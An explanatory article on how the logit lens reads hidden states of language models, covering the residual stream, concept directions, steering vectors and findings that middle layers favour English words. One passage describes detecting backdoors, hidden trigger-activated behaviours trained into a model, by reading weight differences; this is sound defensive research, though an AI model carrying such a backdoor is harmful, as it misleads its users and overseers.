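# Reading concepts inside language models with the logit lens, and using word directions to steer or replace them

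## What happens inside a language model between its input and its output?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that this word comes next. It does this through dozens of layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The rules of that arithmetic come from training, and people can't understand the lists by looking at them directly. The logit lens, one of the simplest tools for interpreting them, takes a list from the middle of the model and turns it into words by applying the model's own last step. That last step contains a list of numbers for each word. Researchers also add one of these word lists to the model's internal state, or exchange one for another, and check whether the answer changes.

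In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. If the model does the same, Texas is an intermediate concept, which the model computes along the way but which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But a model could also have memorised that sentence, or one like it, and skipped Texas. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave the same prompt to Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google small enough to run on a laptop.

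### From text to hidden states

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The Dallas prompt has ten tokens if each word and the colon count as one. For each token, the model looks up a row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, with 2,560 numbers in Gemma-3-4B-it and 1,600 in the largest GPT-2. The row for "Dallas" is the same in every sentence, so at this point the vector contains no information about the question.

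The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 34 in Gemma-3-4B-it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe two main parts in each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Attention gathers information from other tokens. A feedforward network, or MLP, then processes each token on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it. With h for a token's vector as it enters the layer, and h′ for the same vector as it leaves:

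a = h + Attention(h, earlier tokens)

h′ = a + Feedforward(a)

The "h +" and "a +" terms are skip connections, which add each computation's input, unchanged, to its output. The vector h′ is the token's hidden state after that layer.

Because every layer only adds, one can think of each token as having a running total that the layers read from and add to. This total is called the residual stream, a picture that comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer of Gemma-3-4B-it, each token's total is the sum of its embedding and two vectors from each of the 34 layers, 69 vectors in all. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a model do this.

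Attention works by weighted averaging. For the token "is", the layer computes a weight for each token up to and including "is", and the weights sum to 1. It then computes a weighted sum of transformed versions of those tokens' vectors and adds the result to the stream at "is". A layer does this several times in parallel, with different weights and transformations. Nothing else in a transformer moves information from one token to another, so information about Dallas can reach "is" only through attention.

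Each layer also normalises its input, which matters for the logit lens. Before attention and again before the feedforward network, the layer takes a copy of the vector, subtracts the mean of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The vectors (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). The layer then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. (Gemma uses a variant that skips the subtraction.) So the layers respond to the proportions among the numbers in a hidden state and hardly at all to its overall size. The stream itself keeps its original size, so the model needs a final normalisation after the last layer.

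### From the last hidden state to a word

After that final normalisation, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in the token's row and adds up the products. This sum, called a dot product, is the token's logit.

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 2,560, and the vocabulary had three words. Let the final state be (2, 1), and let the rows be (2, 1) for "Austin", (1, 1) for "Dallas" and (0, 1) for "Sacramento". The logit for "Austin" is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. "Dallas" gets 3 and "Sacramento" gets 1.

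Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

probability of word w = e^(logit of w) / sum of e^(logit) over all words

Softmax turns logits of 5, 3 and 1 into probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, so a word whose logit is 2 higher than another's is always about 7.4 times as probable. On the real prompt, Gemma-3-4B-it gives "Austin" a probability of 92 per cent.

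Unembedding does not simply undo embedding, even though many models use the same table for both. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary transformer that has no layers. It would still have to predict the next token, so it should turn "Barack" into "Obama", whereas an exact inverse would return "Barack". In a real model, the layers compute most of this prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream at the first layer as encoding little more than the current token, and at the last layer as a state from which one can read the next token directly. The open question is what the stream holds between those layers, which is the only place a word like "Texas" could appear.

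### The grid, and where an edit can reach

The hidden states form a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer, plus a row for the embeddings at the bottom. The last layer is at the top. In Gemma-3-4B-it the grid has 35 rows, so the ten tokens of the Dallas prompt fill 350 cells, which hold 896,000 numbers in total. The model makes a prediction at the top of every column, but the answer is the one above "is".

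Information moves through this grid upwards within a column and rightwards between columns, but never leftwards. During training the model has to predict every token of a text from the ones before it, which would be trivial if it could attend to later tokens. So the model sets the attention score of every later token to minus infinity, which a softmax turns into a weight of zero.

In the Dallas prompt, the cells above "capital" and "state" therefore hold the same numbers whether the next city is Dallas or Oakland, so the model can begin working out Texas from Dallas only in the "Dallas" column. Since "is" is the only token after "Dallas", the city can influence the answer only through attention from the "is" column to the "Dallas" column at some layer.

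The same rule limits what an edit can do. If a researcher changes the hidden state at "Dallas" after layer 21, these are the cells that can respond:

| | state | containing | Dallas | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 22–34 | same | same | can change | can change |
| Layer 21 | same | same | the edit | same |
| Layers 1–20 | same | same | same | same |

The cell at "is" in layer 21 stays the same because attention in each layer uses the output of the layer below. The edit first reaches "is" at layer 22. This can be too late, because attention in the lower layers may already have carried the relevant information from "Dallas" to "is".

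When a vector v is added at layer 21, the skip connections carry it up to layer 34, but it isn't the only change there. John Hewitt points out in the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that every later layer also receives a different input and so adds a different output, and that neither the normalisation nor the feedforward network responds in proportion to the change. The final state is the old one plus v plus all those differences, and the only way to compute them is to rerun the layers above the edit.

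### What it means to call a concept a direction

A vector of 2,560 numbers is also an arrow in a space of 2,560 dimensions. Someone who calls a concept a direction claims that a fixed arrow corresponds to it, and that a hidden state extends further along that arrow the more strongly the concept is present. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the strength of a concept as the length of the state's projection, or shadow, on the concept's direction. If the direction has length 1, the length of the projection is the dot product of the state and the direction.

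In the two-number example, suppose the Texas direction is (1, 0), which has length 1. The state (4, 3) has a dot product of 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 4 with Texas. Doubling the state to (8, 6) doubles the dot product too. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of their size. It is the dot product divided by both lengths. The state (4, 3) has length 5, so its cosine with Texas is 4 / (5 × 1) = 0.8, and (8, 6) has the same cosine. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, and −1 means opposite. In 2,560 dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 or −0.02. A cosine of 0.3 between two word vectors is therefore far larger than chance would typically produce, though it would look like a poor match in a two-dimensional drawing.

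The Texas and California directions in the example have a cosine of 0.6, so a state containing only Texas, say (5, 0), scores 5 on Texas but also 3 on California. Similarly, adding California to a state also adds some Texas. Real models cannot avoid such overlap entirely, because they have far more to store than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores many concepts in overlapping directions and can do so because only a few are active at once. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for concept directions overwhelming, but warns that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples may pick up other things that happened to occur alongside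 the concept.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent features as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. Reading and editing a particular word requires only the weak version, and only for that word at that layer. The word's direction may change between layers, so a direction that works at one layer may not work at the next.

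The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for inserting it. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), Park and colleagues (2024) gave one definition of a concept's direction that fits reading and another that fits steering. They showed that the two agree when angles are measured with a specially chosen inner product, a generalised form of the dot product. The two are not guaranteed to agree under the ordinary dot product.

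*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and questions whether the directions stand for concepts at all. It proposes that hidden states reflect how the model spreads probability over possible answers, and that a direction seems to mean "Texas" only to the extent that the label matches some group of answers. This is a minority view, but it is hard to dismiss by reading hidden states alone, because a state that favours Texas and a state that favours the answers that go with Texas could look much the same.

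### Reading a state and editing it

Taking the dot product of a hidden state with the Texas direction is an observation, because it measures the state without changing it. Researchers can also run an experiment by editing the state, rerunning the layers above it, and comparing the new output with the old one. The weights and the prompt stay fixed, and the same input always gives the same logits apart from rounding errors, so any larger difference between the two runs comes from the edit.

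Measuring a hidden state cannot show whether later layers use the information in it, but changing the state can. Two models could share identical first 21 layers and differ only in the later ones. In the first model, the later layers take Texas from the Dallas column and retrieve its capital. In the second, they go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to Austin without using the Texas direction. The hidden state at "Dallas" after layer 21 is the same in both models, so no measurement of it can distinguish them. If Texas is replaced with California in that hidden state, however, the first model should answer "Sacramento" while the second still answers "Austin".

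The second model is plausible. Texts that mention Dallas often go on to mention Texas, so a model may benefit from having Texas available at that word whatever the question turns out to be. Lindsey and colleagues found both the two-step route and a shortcut operating in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used their map of the model's internal steps to form hypotheses, then tested these with edits. In one edit, replacing Texas with California did produce "Sacramento". In Gemma-3-4B-it, observation alone would have been misleading. Zahedi and colleagues could read Texas both at "Dallas" and, in higher layers, at "is", but replacing it with California changed the answer to California's capital only when they made the replacement at "Dallas".

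## How does the logit lens turn a hidden state into words, and why use the unembedding matrix?

To find Texas in a hidden state, a researcher needs a rule that turns 2,560 numbers into words, and the logit lens borrows the model's own last step for this. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, write it as

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where h is the hidden state, norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. At the last layer, this formula gives the model's own prediction. At lower layers it still ranks the whole vocabulary, and people usually look at the first few words.

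In Gemma-3-4B-it, the final normalisation divides h by the root mean square of its entries, s, and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Let g be the list of those factors, u_w the row of the unembedding matrix for word w, and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry. Then

score of w = u_w · (g ⊙ h) / s = (g ⊙ u_w) · h / s

So each word's score is the dot product of the hidden state and a fixed direction for that word, divided by s. The direction is the word's row of the unembedding matrix with the factors multiplied in, which only needs to be done once. Dividing by s scales all the scores equally, so it can change how far apart the words' probabilities are but not their order.

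In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist arrived at the lens by thinking of GPT-2's word table, which the model uses for both embedding and unembedding, as a dictionary. Since the dictionary makes sense at the model's input and output, it was natural to try it on the 12th layer or the 33rd. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" as a hedge, expecting the hidden states to contain other information that doesn't show up as token scores.

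The older way to read a hidden state is a linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on the states of one layer. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses* that this requires a separate probe for each layer and a set of labels chosen in advance, such as parts of speech. The logit lens needs no training or labels. Its directions come from the model, so a researcher can't accidentally train it to find something that only the researcher cares about. But the model never applies these directions to its middle layers, so researchers need to justify using them there.

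### What each layer contributes to a score

*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes a lens reading as the model's prediction on the assumption that nothing more enters the residual stream. One can see this from an equation in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, by Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023). In simplified form:

final scores = W_U norm(h + everything the later layers add)

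Setting the later additions to zero leaves the logit lens.

The same idea works for a single layer. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the final hidden state is a sum of 69 vectors. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so if we hold s fixed at its value for the final state, each word's final score is a sum of 69 terms, one for each vector. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the term for a particular layer direct logit attribution.

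Here is a toy model with two numbers per state, two layers and three words: cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1) and car = (−1, 0). We leave out the normalisation for now.

| | Vector added | cat | dog | car | State so far | Top word in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 | (−1, 0) | car |
| Layer 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | −1 | (0, 2) | dog |
| Layer 2 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | −2 | (2, 1) | cat |
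| Total | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −2 | | |

The three middle columns contain the contributions to each word's score. The lens works on the running total, so after layer 1 it shows "dog", even though layer 1 also pushed towards "cat".

A layer can lower a word's score just by adding a large vector unrelated to that word, and this accounting misses the effect because it holds s fixed. Suppose a third layer adds (0, 3) to the final state. The dot product of (0, 3) with cat is 0, so the accounting shows no effect on "cat". But the state grows from (2, 1) to (2, 4), which is twice as long, so the normalisation halves the score of "cat" from about 1.26 to 0.63. The accounting also leaves out a layer's indirect effects through the layers above it.

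### Why the middle layers might use the output's directions

Training compares only the model's predictions with the text, so only the final hidden state has to fit the unembedding matrix. Applying the matrix to an earlier state, such as the one at layer 20, therefore needs a separate justification.

nostalgebraist gave two reasons. The first is the skip connections. A layer that adds nothing passes its input on unchanged, so the identity is very easy for a layer to learn. What layer 10 writes therefore tends to reach layer 34 in the same coordinates.

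The second reason is weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. This is almost the same as penalising the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the model has to change a state by 10 units, and a change of 1 unit takes a weight of 1. If one layer makes the whole change, the penalty is 10² = 100. If ten layers each change the state by 1 unit, the penalty is 10 × 1² = 10. Training therefore favours many small changes over one big one. For these two reasons, a hidden state should move gradually towards its final value without a change of coordinates, which is what the lens needs.

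GPT-2 only partly fits this explanation. After the first layer, its state already looked more like the final output than like the input, whereas nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from one to the other. This comparison used the KL divergence, which scores how much two probability distributions differ but isn't a true distance. After the commenter Gurkenglas pointed this out, nostalgebraist also measured from the input's side and found a much smaller jump, though still a fast one. So the first layer seems to be an exception to the rule of small changes, and weight decay doesn't explain why.

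### A model on which the lens would fail

nostalgebraist also described a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but would defeat the lens. Each of its layers first rotates the vector it receives, in some arbitrary way, before doing anything else. The rotation preserves all the information, but the vectors in between no longer make sense when multiplied by the unembedding matrix.

The three toy words illustrate this. The final state (2, 1) scores 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −2 for car, which softmax turns into 72, 27 and 1 per cent. Now suppose that the layer below stores the same state a quarter turn anticlockwise, as (−1, 2), and that the last layer turns it back. The lens gives this state scores of −1 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for car, so the probability of dog rises to 71 per cent and that of cat drops to 4 per cent. The information is still there, because turning the word directions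 by the same quarter, so that cat becomes (0, 1), dog (−1, 0) and car (0, −1), brings the scores back to 2, 1 and −2.

This toy model has no skip path, so its last layer can replace (−1, 2) with (2, 1). A transformer layer can only add to its input. To make the same change, it would have to add (3, −1), a vector 1.4 times as long as the state itself, just to rotate the state. A transformer layer also works from a normalised copy of its input, so it adds almost the same vector to (−1, 2) as to (−10, 20) and could rotate one of them correctly but not both.

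A real transformer's weights can be multiplied by any rotation without changing its output, as long as the same rotation is used throughout the model. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* for models whose normalisation only rescales vectors, and showed how to convert models that also subtract the mean. Because of the skip connections, the rotation has to be the same from the embedding through every layer to the unembedding matrix. The logit lens gives the same results after such a rotation, since the states and the word directions turn together and their dot products stay the same. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), using a different rotation at each layer requires an extra matrix on the skip path between layers, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have.

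The layers of a transformer share one set of coordinates, in the sense that a vector stays where a layer puts it, but they needn't all use the same direction for Texas. An early layer could write Texas along a direction of its own, and a later layer could read it there and write the result along another. Petrowitsch and colleagues object to the lens on these grounds, arguing that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix.

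Representing an intermediate concept along its unembedding direction can even interfere with the model's answer. Anything written along the "Texas" direction in the column above "is" raises the final score of "Texas", but the right answer there is "Austin", so a later layer would have to cancel or outweigh that effect.

*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual explanation for why a model would use that direction anyway: the network eventually has to express its results in the output's terms, and the easiest way to do that is to organise concepts in those terms throughout. This is plausible for the answer itself, but less so for Texas, which the model never has to output on this prompt.

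In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a reviewer whom Anthropic asked to comment on its 2026 work with the J-lens finds it surprising that applying the unembedding matrix to middle layers works even somewhat, and offers two explanations. In one, a model reading "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" looks up basketball at "Jordan", before the sentence mentions sport, because the fact may be useful later. In some texts, the model will use the fact simply to say "basketball". If it uses the same basketball direction in every text where it looks up the fact, that direction will have something to do with saying the word.

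The other explanation is that the parts of the model need to coordinate on a direction. Many parts write the concept of basketball into the hidden state and many others read it, and any direction works as long as they all use the same one. Each training example nudges the direction slightly. Most of these nudges are arbitrary and cancel out over time, but the nudges towards the output direction add up because that direction is the same in every example.

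The reviewer presents both explanations as best guesses, without experiments, but they could be tested. If they are right, concepts that many parts of the model use should be easier to find with the lens than concepts that one specific part passes to another, which might have a direction that only those two parts use. The lens should also have trouble with concepts that have no token of their own. For example, many models split "22" into two digits, so the unembedding matrix has no row for twenty-two, even if the model has a direction for it.

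### Directions for reading and directions for writing

If the model does represent Texas along the word's unembedding direction, that direction is good for detecting Texas. It may or may not also be the right vector to add to get more Texas. For the model's last step, we can answer that precisely using the two definitions by Park and colleagues that came up earlier.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use two kinds of vector. A word's unembedding vector is its row in the unembedding matrix. A text's embedding is the vector that the model multiplies by this matrix at the end, not a row of the embedding matrix at the bottom of the model. They define a concept as something one can change in isolation, such as male to female or English to French.

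The reading direction for male-to-female is the difference between the rows of "queen" and "king". If the concept is linear, it is parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man". With λ for the embedding of the text, softmax gives

log(probability of "queen" / probability of "king") = λ · (row of "queen" − row of "king")

so the dot product with this direction measures exactly how far the model leans towards "queen".

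The writing direction is the difference between the embeddings of two texts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The texts must differ in sex and in no other concept that can vary freely. Adding this direction to an embedding makes female words more probable relative to male ones, without changing the relative probability of French and English words.

A concept's reading and writing directions usually differ because a good writing direction has to be perpendicular to the reading directions of all the other concepts, and the concept's own reading direction usually isn't. Suppose the reading direction for female is (1, 0) and the one for French is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) raises the female score by 1, but it also raises the French score by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) still raises the female score by 1, but it changes the French score by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so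 (1, −0.75) is the writing direction for female.

Park and colleagues connect the two with what they call a causal inner product. It replaces the ordinary dot product of two reading directions a and b by

aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, which records how the rows vary across the vocabulary. This rests on the assumption that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French says little about whether it is female. Under this product, concepts that can vary freely come out perpendicular, and one gets the writing direction by multiplying the reading direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹. If every row in the toy vocabulary were a mixture of female and French in independent amounts, each with a variance of 1, this multiplication would turn (1, 0) into exactly (1, −0.75).

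They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than those between random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. They then took the text "Long live the", for which the model's top word was "king", and added the male-to-female writing direction in increasing amounts. The top word became "Queen" and then "queen", and at the largest amount "king" was no longer among the top five.

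The same work also shows that the angles between word directions can change without affecting the model's probabilities. Suppose we multiply the first entry of every unembedding row by 10 and divide the first entry of every final vector by 10. The dot products between texts and words stay the same, and so do the probabilities, but the angles between the word rows change. Since training depends only on the probabilities, it doesn't favour one version over another, so a cosine of 0.3 between two word directions might mean very little. But Mackey and colleagues point out that the normalisation in a real transformer measures length in the ordinary way, and stretching one coordinate would change its result, so the ordinary geometry isn't completely arbitrary.

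Reading with the logit lens is therefore better justified than writing with it. A lens score pairs a state with a word's row, just as the model does at the end, and this pairing doesn't depend on how one measures angles between words. Adding a word's row to a state uses a reading direction as a writing direction, and whether that is appropriate does depend on how one measures those angles. But Park and colleagues leave the middle layers to future work, so their theorems don't guarantee that Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a good writing direction at layer 21.

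### Reading weights and other directions as words

One can also multiply the unembedding matrix by vectors from a model's feedforward networks. Each of these networks ends by adding fixed vectors, with as many entries as a hidden state, to the stream in amounts that depend on the input. Multiplying one of these vectors by the unembedding matrix shows which words it promotes whenever it is active, without running the model. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) credit this method to earlier work by Geva and others and extend it to all of a model's weights.

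For attention, they took the matrix that determines how strongly one token attends to another and multiplied it by the word table on both sides. This gave a score for every pair of words in the vocabulary, about 2.5 billion pairs for GPT-2. Going from words back to hidden states requires an inverse of the word table. They used its transpose, which is only an approximate inverse, because people look at just the top few words of a list, and with the standard exact inverse those few words did not represent the vector well. They also ignored the normalisation.

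The results were encouraging but rough. When they trained GPT-2 to judge movie reviews, the changes in its weights translated into words for praising and criticising films. They could match up the layers of two copies of BERT, an older Google model, that had started from different random weights. They also used the words to translate weights from a trained review classifier into a model without that training. In 30 per cent of cases this gave a classifier with 70 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. This would be hard to explain if the readings meant nothing, but it falls far short of showing that any particular reading is right. Most of the work was also on GPT-2, where the lens works reasonably well, and Belrose and colleagues later found several models where it doesn't.

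People still read weights this way. Petrowitsch and colleagues look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a secret trigger. One of their test models mentions whales when its trigger appears. They subtract the original model's weights from the suspect model's, extract the main directions in which the suspect model writes differently, and hope to find "whale" near the top of the word list.

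Unlike a hidden state, such a direction can have an ambiguous sign. They extract it with singular value decomposition, which splits the weight change into pairs of an input pattern and an output direction. Flipping the sign of both leaves their product unchanged, so the sign of the output direction is arbitrary, and they read it both ways. In the toy vocabulary, (1, 0) gives the order cat, dog, car, and (−1, 0) gives car, dog, cat. The difference between the average states of two models has a clear sign, because it points from one model's average to the other's.

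The normalisation rescales its input to a standard length, so a direction of length 0.01 gives practically the same list of words, with the same probabilities, as one of length 100. For example, (0.01, 0) read on its own puts "cat" clearly in first place, but adding it to the state (0, 2) leaves "dog" far ahead. A word's high probability therefore doesn't show how much the direction would change a real prediction. Petrowitsch and colleagues leave out the softmax and compare only the ranks of words.

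In models like GPT-2, the normalisation also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset. Subtracting the mean reduces a direction whose entries are all equal to zero, so it has no effect on the word scores. The offset adds an amount to each word's score that doesn't depend on the input. It belongs in the reading of a state because the model includes it in its prediction, but in the reading of a direction it would obscure the direction's own effect and stop the opposite direction from giving the reversed list.

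The logit lens decodes a direction from layer 5 as if it reached the output unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues list this as a weakness and also try the J-lens, which first multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates the effect of the later layers. The logit lens is the special case in which this matrix is the identity.

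## What concepts does the logit lens show in the middle layers?

In GPT-2, the lens mostly showed guesses at the next word. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer version of the model on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top words in the lowest layers were often nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave shallow guesses, which had the right part of speech or style but were otherwise wrong, and then better ones, although some tokens skipped a stage. After "GPT-3, an", the intermediate guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor", which makes the biology term "autoreceptor", and then the correct "oregressive". After "175", it showed "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma, and the correct word was "billion".

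Each column starts from the embedding of its input token, but that token almost never appeared among the top words. nostalgebraist first took this to mean that GPT-2 immediately discards its input and then works only on predictions. In one example, however, the model must have kept some record of a word that the lens's top words didn't show. The text gave one meaning of plasma after the words "when people say plasma", and later repeated "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word reached the top only in the very last layers.

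In an addendum, nostalgebraist checked how each layer ranked the input token. Its rank was often in the hundreds or thousands, out of 50,257 tokens. A word ranked 1,000th won't appear in a list of top words, but it is still ahead of 98 per cent of the vocabulary, so a word missing from the lens's top words may still be in the hidden state. The first "plasma" kept a strikingly high rank in its own column. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later tokens can copy them, but this doesn't explain why the model failed to preserve "G" and "PT", which were also new to the text.

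In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) counted the early guesses of GPT-2 and three newer models on Wikipedia passages, using the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top guesses after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. About 80 per cent of those early guesses had changed by the last layer. The researchers' explanation is that a very common word is the safest guess before attention has gathered much context. However, the tuned lens's correction includes a constant that doesn't depend on the hidden state, and this constant alone can favour common words. The researchers ran further checks and took the results as confirmation that the guesses reflect information in the early states.

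On multiple-choice questions, the same lens showed the letters A to D rising to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the model, which then chose among them in the later layers. Gupta and colleagues tested this with an edit that doesn't depend on any lens. They copied hidden states from a run in which the model judged whether a text was positive or negative into a run with a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at a low layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a higher one. The change came at about the layer where the lens first showed all the valid options at the top, so in this case the lens readings predicted the edit's effect.

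### Steps on the way to an answer

Intermediate concepts like Texas differ from guesses at the next word, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has clearer examples of them, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a two-step question with the answer "red", the logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. On another prompt, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

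In the arithmetic example, the next token was "edly", so neither number was an early guess at it, and the model never wrote either number. The model still represented both numbers along their unembedding directions. This boosted two wrong next tokens, and the last layers had to outweigh that boost.

In a third prompt, written in Chinese, the model had to give the opposite of 小 ("small"). The lens first showed the operation, "opposite", and then the result, "big" or "large", both in English. The Chinese answer, 大, appeared last.

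Gurnee and colleagues judge that the logit lens captures much of the same content as their J-lens in the layers where it works, and they call it very useful in practice. But below 58% of the model's depth, it gave only fragments such as "vah" on the Mars prompt. On two other prompts, a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, its readings were mostly noise. They chose these prompts to illustrate how the lenses differ, so the examples show that the logit lens can find intermediate concepts, but not how often.

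### English words in other languages

The Chinese antonym fits a pattern that *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) had found in Llama-2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, "fleur", to translate. The right answer is 花, but in the middle layers the lens showed the English word "flower", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

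They ran this with several languages and on two other tasks, repeating a word and filling a gap in a sentence. For Chinese, they picked words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so that they could compare the two probabilities directly at each layer. On the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Then the English word rose sharply and declined again, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. This is what happened on the translation task in the largest version, which has 80 layers:

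| Layers | Entropy | Language ahead | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | neither | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to 30% |

Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probability over the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens the maximum is about 15 bits, so at 14 bits the lens is close to guessing at random. Token energy measures how much of a hidden state lies near the word directions at all:

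energy² = (average squared cosine between the state and each word's row) / (average squared cosine between the rows themselves)

A figure of 100 per cent would mean that a state is as close to the words as the words are to one another. At 20 per cent, most of the state points in directions that have little effect on any word's score, so the lens misses most of what the state contains.

The lens can give a word a high probability even when the state points mostly in other directions, because the states are long. In this model, a normalised state has a length of about 90 and the average word row has a length of 1.52, so a word's score is roughly 138 times its cosine with the state. A word with a cosine of 0.10 scores 13.8, and one with a cosine of 0.05 scores 6.9. Softmax then makes the first word about 1,000 times as probable as the second, although neither is close to the state's direction.

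Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language, and that these concepts lie closer to the English words because so much of the training data was in English. On their view, the state that the lens decodes as "flower" also contains the target language and other context, which the lens mostly doesn't show. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English first.

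The repetition task in Chinese was an exception, because the Chinese word rose alongside the English one. Wendler and colleagues think this could be because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with only 13 per cent of the Russian ones, which made going through English less necessary. Their Estonian results count against this explanation, since Estonian also overtook English in the intermediate layers on the repetition task, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

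Neel Nanda, who reviewed Anthropic's J-lens work at its request, raised another possible explanation in 2026. The words for "flower" in two languages probably have similar directions, and English words may have longer rows in the unembedding matrix because they are more common. A longer row gives a higher score at the same angle. Suppose two words both have a cosine of 0.10 with a Llama-2 state, but one row has the average length of 1.52 and the other is one standard deviation longer, at 1.75. Their scores are about 13.8 and 15.8, which makes the second word eight times as probable even though the state points equally towards both.

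Wendler and colleagues give the average length and its spread for the whole vocabulary, not for each language, so we can't tell from their figures whether this happened. One could check by ranking the words by cosine instead of score. Nanda raised this as a worry but still thought, on balance, that the model represents things in English by default. The objection also applies only to the choice between "flower" and 花. Longer English rows wouldn't explain why "flower" ranked above all the other English words, so the concept would still be there even if the English were an artefact.

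Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the English readings depend on the method. They applied three methods to the same hidden states: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a statistical model that doesn't use the unembedding matrix. For the statistical model, they fitted one cluster at each layer to the states from texts in each language, then calculated which cluster a new state most resembled. The logit lens gave English the most weight, while the clusters gave more weight to the language of the task, especially between 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the language model's layers.

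We would expect this if long English rows were inflating the readings, but it could also happen without inflation. A state could sit among the Turkish states because it still contains the information that the prompt is in Turkish, while the concept in it lies closest to an English word. Even when Bayazit and colleagues used the clusters, the states in Aya-23, a multilingual model, resembled English ones much more often for a stretch of layers, which the length of word rows can't explain. They point out that there is no known right answer to judge the three methods against.

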